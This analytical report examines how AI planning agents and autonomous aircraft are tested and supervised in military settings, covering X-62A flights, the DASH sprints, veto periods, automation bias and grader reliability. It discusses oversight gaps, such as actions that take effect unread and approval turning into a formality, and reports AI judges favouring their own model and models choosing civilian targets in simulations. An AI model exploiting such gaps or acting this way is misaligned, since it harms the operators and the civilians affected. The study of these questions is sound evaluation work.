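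Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights aren't a test record for any single version of the software.

Safety pilots rode in the X-62A and could disengage the AI independently of it. Kohler explains that the lack of such independent control was one reason for the long-standing ban on machine learning in flight-critical systems. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. It flew defensive manoeuvres first, to build confidence in its safety, then offensive ones, including nose-to-nose passes. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

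An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot who waited for a visible mistake at the closest point would probably have been too late, so much of the protection must have come from the gradual build-up and the distance limits. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI had won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely, and the trial supports that claim much better than any claim about fighting skill. It is also weak evidence about supervision in a headquarters, because the pilots in the X-62A were there to monitor the system, while a J-4 duty officer would also have to answer the telephone and finish a fuel report.

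In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). That September, engineers tested software that keeps the aircraft within set limits by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. Pilots deliberately pushed against the limits, and the software passed all 14 test points (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Similarly, a separate program could check each action a headquarters agent proposes against the authority table and block any that the table forbids.

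In 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* said the X-62A tests still lacked several things, including real sensors, jamming and an enemy who doesn't cooperate. Real sensors were added by April 2026, when agents used live data from an infrared pod to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). A parallel programme put a third-party agent on the aircraft and tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within their operating limits, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin had already announced missile-evasion flights in February, Army Recognition reports.

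The work has also extended to standard F-16s, which a programme called VENOM fits with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), the team followed the same cautious order, with simulation from 2024, months of ground tests, check flights in June 2026 and flights under an agent's control in July. DARPA (2026) plans to use these aircraft to test several agents at once.

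*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an October 2026 demonstration in which an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to an uncrewed YFQ-44A, whose software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that the software company Shield AI claims another first, saying its program flew several uncrewed aircraft in formation and coordinated their tactics.

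Uncrewed aircraft put no crew at risk, but they also have no safety pilot on board. One such aircraft, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, though nobody was hurt. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the manufacturer traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. The crash is a reason to test the ordinary software around an agent, such as an autopilot, as carefully as the agent itself.

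### Automation bias and approval as a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. It matters most in the two placements where a person supervises the agent, because that person is supposed to catch its errors.

Richard and colleagues' review of the human-factors research cites a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. That analysis found that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but also leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. An exercise made up of routine problems will therefore tend to favour the most automated placement. The invented trial includes six problems with a false fuel figure partly for this reason.

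Earlier work by Endsley and Kiris helps explain the pattern. People who monitor a system take in information more passively than people who do the work themselves. They notice failures later and need time to regain their understanding of the situation before they can act. Reliability makes this worse because people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right.

Giving the officer in charge more time may help more than choosing a more experienced officer. In studies of people who supervise remote vehicles or several machines at once, the time available often predicted a successful takeover better than experience did, though this may not hold exactly for officers reading plans. Having the agent explain itself also looks like a doubtful remedy. More transparency tends to improve people's performance, but explanations can also increase over-reliance when they are hard to follow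 or merely make a suggestion sound more plausible.

Approval can then become a formality. Approval rates rise both when an agent improves and when officers stop checking its proposals. Suppose five of 100 proposals are bad and a J-4 officer approves 95. The officer may have rejected exactly the five bad ones, or may have rejected five at random, which would let through about 95% of the bad ones on average. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so testers need proposals whose faults they already know.

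### When review takes longer than planning

In a US Air Force trial covered in the next section, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to write three. If an officer needed two minutes to review each plan, reviewing the software's ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff spent writing theirs.

The staff's plans need review too. At two minutes each, the reviews add six minutes, for a total of 22. The software's plans take 20 minutes and eight seconds from start to finish, so its lead shrinks from almost 16 minutes to less than two. Even that may overstate the software's lead, because officers check much of a plan as they write it.

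The headquarters could review only three of the ten plans, which would take six minutes, but somebody has to choose them. If the officer picks three at random, the best plan has only a 30% chance of being among them. If the agent picks them, it makes much of the decision before the officer starts reading. Two officers could split the ten plans and finish in ten minutes, though they would need more time to compare their assessments.

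A better first step is to let an ordinary program reject plans that can't work. In the invented trial, the program can check each plan against the database in seconds to see whether it is executable. If it rejects four of the ten plans, the officer's review falls to 12 minutes. The officer can spend that time on what the program can't check, such as whether the fuel figure is believable.

The bottleneck is more dangerous when the agent's actions take effect unless an officer vetoes them. Suppose the loss of a base leads the agent to announce 12 actions at once, each with a ten-minute veto period. An officer who needs two minutes to review each action can review five before the time runs out, and the other seven take effect unread. Richard and colleagues point out that in such a system the agent's output, rather than the size of the staff, determines how much each officer has to monitor. Officers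 have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. The invented headquarters therefore limits how many actions the agent can have waiting, and any action beyond that limit requires explicit approval.

### What observers should record

| Sign | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Time between opening a proposal and approving it | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the plan |
| Overrides (proposals that officers reject or change), with reasons | Whether officers still use their judgement, and what the agent gets wrong |
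| Planted errors that officers approve | How much protection the review gives |
| Checks outside the agent, such as calls to an air base | Whether staff still compare the agent's picture with other evidence |
| Actions that take effect unread | A veto period too short for the workload |
| Time to notice that the agent has stopped or its data is old | Whether the staff could take over |

Observers need to read approval times together with the number of planted errors officers catch. Suppose the median approval time falls from 110 seconds to 25 over a week of practice. If officers still catch nine of ten planted errors, they have probably learned where to look, but if they catch only four, they have probably stopped reading what they approve.

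Overrides need the same care, because rejecting a sound plan is also a mistake. After play, umpires in the invented headquarters judge the rejected and approved plans together, without knowing which is which. If they find that 12 of 20 rejected plans were sound, the staff may be trusting the agent too little, and its developer should ask the officers who rejected those 12 why they did so.

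## Comparing staffs with and without agents

To find out whether an agent improves a headquarters' planning, testers have to give the same problems to staffs with the agent and staffs without it. Observers can log every proposal that officers accept or reject, but the log can't show how well the staff would have planned without the agent. Most exercises don't include this comparison because it takes a second headquarters or a second run with the same one, and a training commander has little use for either.

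### Making the comparison fair

Planners should draw lots to decide which teams get the agent. A commander who chooses will probably give new software to the keenest officers, who might have done better anyway. With only a few teams, though, a draw can still produce uneven groups. Suppose two of six teams are much stronger than the others, and the planners draw three to use the agent. Both strong teams end up in the same group in eight of the 20 possible draws.

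In a crossover design, every team works both with the agent and without it, so analysts can compare each team with itself. Half the teams should start with the agent and half without, because people get better with practice whatever tools they have. Varying the order doesn't remove all of its effects, though. A team that has watched the agent stagger its tankers may copy the idea when it later works without the agent, which would make the agent look less useful than it is.

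Teams also need equal training time with and without the agent. If they spend two days learning to use the agent on refuelling problems, they should also spend two days practising such problems by hand, or the extra practice will make the agent look more useful than it is. Equal hours still don't produce equal skill at both methods, since some officers may have planned by hand for ten years. It helps to continue the training until their planning times with the agent stop improving.

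Both staffs also need the same information. If an engineer spends a week tidying spreadsheets for the agent, exercise planners should either count that week as work needed to use the agent or give both staffs the tidy spreadsheets.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment without these precautions at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way while two others built AI agents to do the same job. The larger group took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 person-hours against four. But there was only one team of each kind, and the teams contained different people. The larger group's time also included half an hour of rehearsal, while the pair spent all of their two hours setting up the agents and generating the products.

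The scoring was also a problem. Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing as 60% equivalent to the students', or 90% without the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. Full marks meant an exact match with the human product, so an agent would lose marks for correcting a student's mistake. The scale also couldn't reward the agents' mission statement for being clearer than the students', as Weist and Kepley thought it was.

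### What to measure

Measuring how long a team takes requires a fixed start and finish. In the hypothetical refuelling trial, the clock starts when the damage report arrives and stops when the team hands over a plan it is ready to brief. The total therefore includes the time officers spend checking the agent's work.

The share of workable plans depends on which plans the analysts count. Suppose an agent drafts ten plans, seven of them workable, and a staff writes three, all workable. The staff has the higher share, but the agent has produced more workable plans. Since a commander can carry out only one plan, each team in the invented trial recommends a single plan and is graded on it.

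Graders should measure the breadth of options separately and count only differences that a commander would care about. Ten schedules that send the same tankers to the same base five minutes apart count as one option. In the invented trial, graders count two plans as different if they use different bases, give up different missions or accept a different main risk.

To measure missed risks, experts list the dangers in each problem before play, such as a second attack on the nearest surviving base. Graders then count how many each plan fails to address. If a team spots a danger that the experts overlooked, the graders add it to the list and check every other plan against it.

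Evaluators usually measure workload with a questionnaire, such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, time pressure and effort. Answers given after a stressful two hours may not be very accurate, so a timed measure is also useful, such as how long staff take to answer the telephone.

Trust is justified when officers accept the agent's sound proposals and reject its faulty ones. A simple measure of this is the acceptance rate for sound proposals minus the rate for faulty ones. If a team accepts 54 of 60 sound proposals (90%) and 3 of 12 faulty ones (25%), it scores 65 points. A team that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. A survey asking officers how much they trust the agent can't show whether that trust is justified.

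### The Air Force's DASH series

The best-documented public comparisons come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, software developers build planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft during operations, test them. The Air Force divides battle management into a series of decisions, and each of the first three events covered one. A later event called MASH linked the three decisions.

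| Event | Task | Participants | Design | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue and resupply | Five software teams; US and Canadian battle managers | A run without the tools, then a run with them on similar problems | Average decision time fell to a seventh; the software gave three times as many valid solutions; its errors were on par with people's |
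| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon system for a target | Seven software teams; Air Force crews | Crews working alone, then with tools that developers built after watching them | Answers in under ten seconds; 30 times more options; accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write whole courses of action | Seven software teams; US, Canadian and British operators | Software and people working from the same briefing | 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of people's |
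| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Seven software teams; Air Force and Space Force operators | Linked tools from different developers, which operators tested and developers revised | No figures, only early trends towards faster decisions |
| DASH, reported in September 2026 | Ambiguous problems across several domains, with rules of engagement that change during play | A mixed crew with a Space Force leader; competing firms | Baseline runs, and runs with the firms' tools | No figures |

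DASH 1 had a baseline, which many trials lack. But the run without tools came first, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official account from an Air Force public affairs office. By the second run, the battle managers had already practised once and had helped the developers refine the tools. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold drop in decision time, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

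The other DASH 1 figures are not all based on the same comparison. The sevenfold drop is for people using the tools. The software by itself then "responded to more than twice as many dilemmas" as people alone. If it also produced three times as many valid solutions, it produced less than one and a half times as many per dilemma answered.

### Two accounts of DASH 2

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a favourable account of the second event. It reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was as accurate as people after two weeks of development. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but this is a forecast that the developers would need to confirm by testing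 the repaired software on new problems.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the series, gave reporters a more cautious account. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human planners produced three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. The errors were subtle, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

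Reports differ even on how much faster the software was. Breaking Defense calculates that it was 400 times faster, while the magazine reports one plan in ten seconds against 16 minutes for a person, or 96 times faster. Ten plans against three is also far short of the official "30 times more options", so that figure must measure something else, perhaps the total over a whole session.

The two accounts of accuracy can both be true, because some of the human plans may not have been viable either. But equal accuracy is less reassuring when there are so many more plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70% are valid, 90 of them are faulty. A staff that writes ten options with the same accuracy has only three faulty ones to find. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing collected workload data at DASH 2, which might show how operators coped with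 the extra options, but the official account gives no workload figures.

### Testing the DASH 3 headline

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third event, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. In one problem, much like the invented refuelling case, the planners had to reroute aircraft after damage to their home base.

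The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people in general, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate its accuracy. If seven tools each had a true accuracy of 80%, and graders marked 30 plans from each, the best would score about 90% on average through luck. A fairer method is to choose the best tool on half of the problems, then grade it on the other half against both the best human team and a typical one. Luck can hardly explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores.

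The operators were also working outside their specialty. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* describes problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electronic signal, but most operators knew air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and weapons data. Specialists with familiar data would presumably have done better than 48%.

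Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained these choices to Breaking Defense. The Air Force wants to connect planning across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, so the problems had to cross those domains. Using unclassified data let six companies take part and avoided what might have been months of waiting for new software to be approved for classified networks. The organisers deliberately put the operators under time pressure because battle managers would be under pressure in a war. Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing material.

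These are good reasons for a trial meant to find promising software, but they don't make the comparison even. The company behind the 97% had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. People had to read the 20 pages and remember them, and Ohlund said they often forgot or misremembered details. If memory was the main difficulty, a searchable copy of the briefing might have closed some of the gap without any AI. Adding a third group of operators with such a copy would have been an easy way to test this.

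The 97% is also weak evidence that the tools can allow for weather that nobody has announced. The infrared-weapon error at DASH 2 came from ignoring cloud, yet at DASH 3 controllers white-carded weather effects such as closed airfields. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, or invented outputs, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out errors like the one at DASH 2. The official account also omits who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which came from software.

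The most useful number, how often officers using the software produce a valid plan, is missing. A headquarters needs it because it would give the tool to its officers. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator at the event, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her trust in the system grew during the event. A comparison of staffs would measure whether operators like her find and fix the faulty 20%.

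DASH 3 does support the narrower claim that at least one tool, given well-prepared data, could write valid plans for unfamiliar problems much faster than people under pressure. Ohlund thought none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, which is unlikely, cutting the time for one of them by 90% would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

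### MASH, the 2026 sprint and Capstone

MASH tested whether tools from different developers could pass work to one another. One proposed actions, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third built full plans. Errors accumulate as work passes from one tool to the next. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on only 73% of problems.

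According to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. This helps the experiment because operators could not prefer a tool for its nicer screen. But the developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. The laboratory's lead for the event reported more and better plans in the second week, when the operators had more practice and the tools had improved, so nobody can separate the effect of practice from that of better software.

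The only specific number comes from one participant, Capt. Adam Sochia, who said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier and that they could now finish five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was continuing and the early trends resembled those of previous events.

The design improved somewhat at the next sprint. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, 2026), published on 8 September, describes software that measured each baseline run and each run with a company's tool, and showed the results immediately. The Air Force therefore has the measurements for a proper comparison but has published none of them.

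The laboratory also said its data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in every domain. One mixed crew seems weak evidence for that. A better test would give air problems and space problems to separate crews from each service and compare their errors.

The Air Force's November 2025 Capstone looks closest to the invented refuelling trial. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* reports that staff re-planned missions after air base closures, bad weather and weapons shortages. Participants came from three other US services and from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They used Palantir's Target Workbench and a tool for tracking friendly forces, and Maven supported work on a second set of problems about targeting.

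During the event, Maven gained the ability to accept a type of tactical message that the services use to exchange data. An Air Force commander said that the tools let operators make better-informed decisions, but the published account gives no times or error rates with and without the tools. Since the participants ran the same scenario throughout, adding some unassisted runs might have been fairly easy.

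### The Thunderforge claim and a proposal for mandatory trials

Scale AI makes a numerical claim for planning agents at the level of a combatant command. In March 2025, the company won a prototype contract to lead Thunderforge, a planning project for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, with software from Anduril and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). Indo-Pacific Command then planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

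An advertisement for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut planning time by 36% and mentions real-world results from Thunderforge. No underlying study appears to be public, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim. The figure is also ambiguous. Cutting planning time by 36% would shorten a ten-hour job to six hours and 24 minutes, but working 36% faster, as in the title, would shorten it to about seven hours and 21 minutes. A buyer would also want to know how many staffs took part, what they used before and whether their plans got better or worse.

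In a paper on wargaming, Scale AI recommends that every major US wargame that uses AI compare staffs with and without agents. The Deputy Secretary of Defense would order the trials. The Joint Staff's J-7 directorate, which handles joint training and experimentation, would set the framework with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the services and combatant commands would run them. The trials would compare how fast the staffs plan, the quality of their courses of action, how well they identify risks, and how they perform under pressure.

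The proposal deserves support even though Scale sells these agents and the same paper calls for an aggressive, force-wide surge in experimentation with them. A rule that requires a control group could expose a bad product. Under Scale's plan, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Agent Network, would share responsibility for the test standards with the Pentagon's independent testing office. It would be safer to give that responsibility to the testing office alone.

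Requiring a comparison in every major wargame may also be too much. Large events rarely have two full headquarters available, and a token comparison between a good staff and a tired one would be worse than no comparison. The Pentagon could first require a controlled trial in a simulated headquarters, then use the large event to check whether the effect persists.

### How people grade plans

Some grading needs no judgement. A program can check whether a refuelling plan can be carried out, but it should check the plan against the true state of the simulated world. If it uses the database that the teams saw, a plan built on a false fuel figure will pass.

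Experts have to judge the rest, such as whether a plan leaves the tankers exposed to another attack. They need written criteria, and should each mark a plan alone before discussing it. It takes some work to hide which teams had the agent, because a language model's smooth prose is often recognisable. A clerk can retype every plan into one standard form, and after marking each plan the experts can guess whether its team had the agent. If they guess right much more than half the time, the clerk hasn't hidden enough.

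Experts would need a long time to read hundreds of plans, so AI graders are attractive. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models' military decisions, three experts in military law turned principles such as proportionality into checklists, and a language model grades each course of action against them. The grader may only apply the checklists, which limits how much its own preferences can affect the grade.

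### What happens when an AI grader judges twice

How much freedom an AI grader has may matter more than which model it is. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this on a wargame with an AI referee. A player states the odds that an action will work, the referee turns the odds into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine games with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as referees, keeping the original die rolls so that only the referee's ruling could change an outcome.

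Running the same model again as referee changed about 3% to 6% of outcomes when it could only adjust a target set by the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it chose the target freely. In the second case, switching to the other company's model changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to be confident of even this difference.

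Totals can conceal these changes. A panel of four models disagreed with the rulebook on 40 actions, but the number of successes rose by only eight because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. One of the game's published conclusions depended on just 15 rulings, and its frequency changed each time Epstein re-ran a referee.

The models also gave no useful sign of when they might be wrong. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and wide disagreement among them didn't predict which rulings would differ from the rulebook's. Epstein also cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that AI judges tend to favour text from their own model. This bias could raise the scores of staffs with the agent, so the AI grader should at least come from a different developer than the agent.

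Epstein's preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and it covers a single scenario on a game engine from his own organisation. It has no correct answers or human referees to compare the AI grading against, so it can't show that AI graders are less consistent than officers, who also change their minds, or that the more consistent method is more accurate. Epstein acknowledges that he hasn't yet tested whether the results hold for grading written work.

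Still, the figures are worrying for a small trial. The invented headquarters compares 72 plans with 72 others, and a single plan could decide whether it meets its quality criterion. If an AI grader changed 15% of its verdicts on a second reading, about 22 of the 144 plans would switch between pass and fail. At 5%, about seven would. Epstein recommends that evaluators publish how much freedom the grader had, its exact settings, how often it disagrees with itself, and how many graded items each conclusion rests on. Any exercise that uses an AI grader could easily do this, since the only extra work is grading the plans twice.

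### A design for the invented trial

The planners of the invented trial first sort its 24 problems into 12 pairs of similar difficulty. All six teams work on the same problem at the same time in separate rooms, so nobody can hear the answer over lunch. For the first problem in each pair, the planners draw three teams to use the agent. For the second, the other three teams have it. The first day might look like this:

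| Problem | Teams with the agent | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D | B, E, F |
| 2 | B, E, F | A, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, F | C, D, E |
| 4 | C, D, E | A, B, F |

Each team uses the agent on exactly one problem in each pair, so it works on 12 problems with the agent and 12 without, as planned, and there are 72 plans in each condition. Every problem and every hour of the week appears equally often in both conditions, so hard problems and growing experience can't favour either one. The six problems with a false fuel figure form three of the pairs, so each team gets three of them with the agent and three without.

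In the week before the trial, every team spends two days practising with the agent and two days planning by hand, on problems that don't appear in the trial. Teams without the agent keep the fuel and aircraft databases and the scheduling program that the agent uses, and they operate the program themselves. If they lost the program, the trial might credit the agent with the value of ordinary scheduling software.

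After each problem, officers fill in the workload questionnaire, and a clerk retypes the recommended plan. The program checks whether the plan is executable. Two umpires who never meet the teams then mark the risks the plan missed and guess whether the team had the agent. No AI grades the plans, since the umpires can read 144 short plans in a few days.

The planners can't hide the agent from the officers who use it, and people often try harder with new equipment when they know somebody is watching. The planners reduce this effect by telling the teams that the headquarters is evaluating both ways of working, and by putting the same number of observers in every room. They also compare the first two days with the last two. If the agent's advantage shrinks as its novelty wears off, the later results are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

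## How many runs are enough

The hypothetical trial produces 72 plans from teams with the agent and 72 from teams without it. Whether that is enough depends on how large the agent's effect is, how much its answers vary, and whether the plans in each group are independent of one another.

A live joint exercise offers far less evidence. It may last ten days and fill thousands of pages of logs, but it has only one commander leading one staff against one opposing force, in one run of weather. The days also depend on each other. If the staff sends its tankers to a distant base on Monday, that choice affects every fuel decision until Friday, so an analyst who counts 40 decisions does not have 40 independent observations. The whole exercise is close to one observation of whether headquarters with the agent win more campaigns than those without it.

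### Why an agent answers differently the second time

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most probable token, the same input often produces different outputs. This happens because servers process many users' requests together, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first.

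A single token can change the outcome of an agent's run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent that attempted the same programming task twice at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and completed the task.

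Richard and colleagues describe how two staffs can give the same problem to the same planning agent and get different options, though neither staff has made a mistake. The time the agent takes varies too. Richard and colleagues also warn that the usual statistics assume repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. That assumption fails if the agent keeps its memory between runs.

### How much agents vary

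Bjarnason and his co-authors collected 60,000 attempts at 500 software-repair tasks, running each agent on the full set ten times in each configuration. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs the set once and reports a gain of two or three points may therefore be reporting chance variation.

Each agent needs roughly 15.7 × (σ/δ)² passes, where σ is the standard deviation between passes and δ is the difference to detect. This assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes nine passes and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

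Average scores over many tasks are fairly steady from run to run because good and bad luck partly cancel. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the average success rates of two models had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.7 points over three runs. Scores on a single task vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

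An average over 500 tasks is little help to a headquarters that has just lost an air base and has only that one task. One agent in the 60,000-attempt study solved 34% of tasks on a typical attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and only 16% all five times. The 34% figure is the relevant one for an officer who asks for a single plan, though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 53%.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including models from mid-2026 such as GPT-5.5, five times on each task. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and small models were frequently as consistent as large ones. The researchers suspect that larger models can tackle a problem in more ways, so their approach varies more between runs.

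The closest civilian test to the refuelling problem is probably *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation. Three runs of one agent gave different results, but it always did best on the easy problems and much worse on the medium and hard ones. Three runs can reveal an effect that large, but they are a poor way to choose between two good agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Identical runs differed more than the six averages did, and comparisons of three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the combinations reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The study covers a single job, so those numbers won't transfer directly to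 tanker schedules.

There is less evidence from military settings. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five models gave inconsistent advice on the same crisis, well beyond differences of wording, but all five are now old. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three models through 90 simulated conflicts and counted how often they chose civilian targets. The rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. If each model played 30 of the conflicts, the 16.7% rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 35%. Thirty conflicts are enough to show that a model chose civilian targets, but not to estimate precisely how often it does so. Nobody seems to have published how much an agent's results vary from run to run when it works with a military staff.

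### Can 72 plans show an improvement?

Suppose teams without the agent produce workable plans 48% of the time, the rate Henley reports for people at DASH 3. Suppose the agent raises this to 70%, the share of valid recommendations the U.S. Department of War reports for one DASH 2 tool before a proposed repair. The figures come from different events and serve here as an example of a large but believable improvement.

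The planners accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference, in either direction, when none exists. They also want an 80% chance of detecting this improvement if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of plans they need in each condition is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ = 0.48, p₂ = 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.59. The answer is just over 77, so they need 78 plans with the agent and 78 without. Their 72 fall slightly short and give a power of about 77%, which is hardly a disaster. A smaller improvement would be a bigger problem: to detect a rise from 48% to 60%, they would need about 270 plans in each condition.

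The formula assumes that the plans are independent and unmatched. Matching can reduce the number needed. Some problems are hard with or without the agent, so analysts can pair a plan from each condition on the same problem and ignore pairs where both plans succeed or both fail. If success on the same problem is correlated at 0.3 between the two conditions, about 58 pairs are enough. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends McNemar's test for such pairs. If only the agent's plan works in 21 of the 72 pairs, and only the other plan works in five, the test statistic is (|21 − 5| − 1)² / 26, or about 8.7, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

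An exercise can need more runs when plans from the same team tend to be similar in quality. If the planners had given the agent to three teams for the whole week, each team would have contributed 24 plans to one condition, and a strong team would have done well on most of its 24. Analysts allow for this by dividing the number of plans by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of plans per team and ρ is the correlation between plans from the same team. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.3, so the three teams' 72 plans carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the power falls to roughly 30%.

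The invented trial avoids most of this loss because every team works in both conditions, so a strong team raises both totals. But the agent may suit some teams better than others, and the trial has only six observations of how well it suits a team, one per team, no matter how many problems each team attempts.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes no serious error, such as a plan that leaves aircraft without fuel, in its 72 attempts. Its true error rate could still be about 4%. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)⁷², which equals 5% when p is 4.1%. At that rate, a headquarters that re-plans twice a day would make a serious error about every 12 days. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of the 4.1% limit.

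To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the agent must complete 299 runs in a row without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The trial produces 12 runs with the agent each day, so this would take 25 days. If one error occurs, the agent needs 473 runs in total.

One of the planners' criteria allows teams with the agent to pass on the false fuel figure in up to three of 18 attempts. At the same confidence, three failures in 18 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 38%. A team that had stopped checking altogether would fail this criterion, but meeting it doesn't establish that a team checks well. The planners could plant false figures in more problems, although officers who find one every morning will start looking for them.

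### Six thousand solutions to twenty problems

At DASH 2, two companies each produced 6,000 solutions, or about 300 per problem. Solutions to the same problem resemble one another, since a tool that misreads the weather in one will probably misread it in the next. The divisor from the team example therefore applies too, with m = 300.

| Correlation within a problem | Divisor | Equivalent independent solutions |
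|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 150.5 | 40 |

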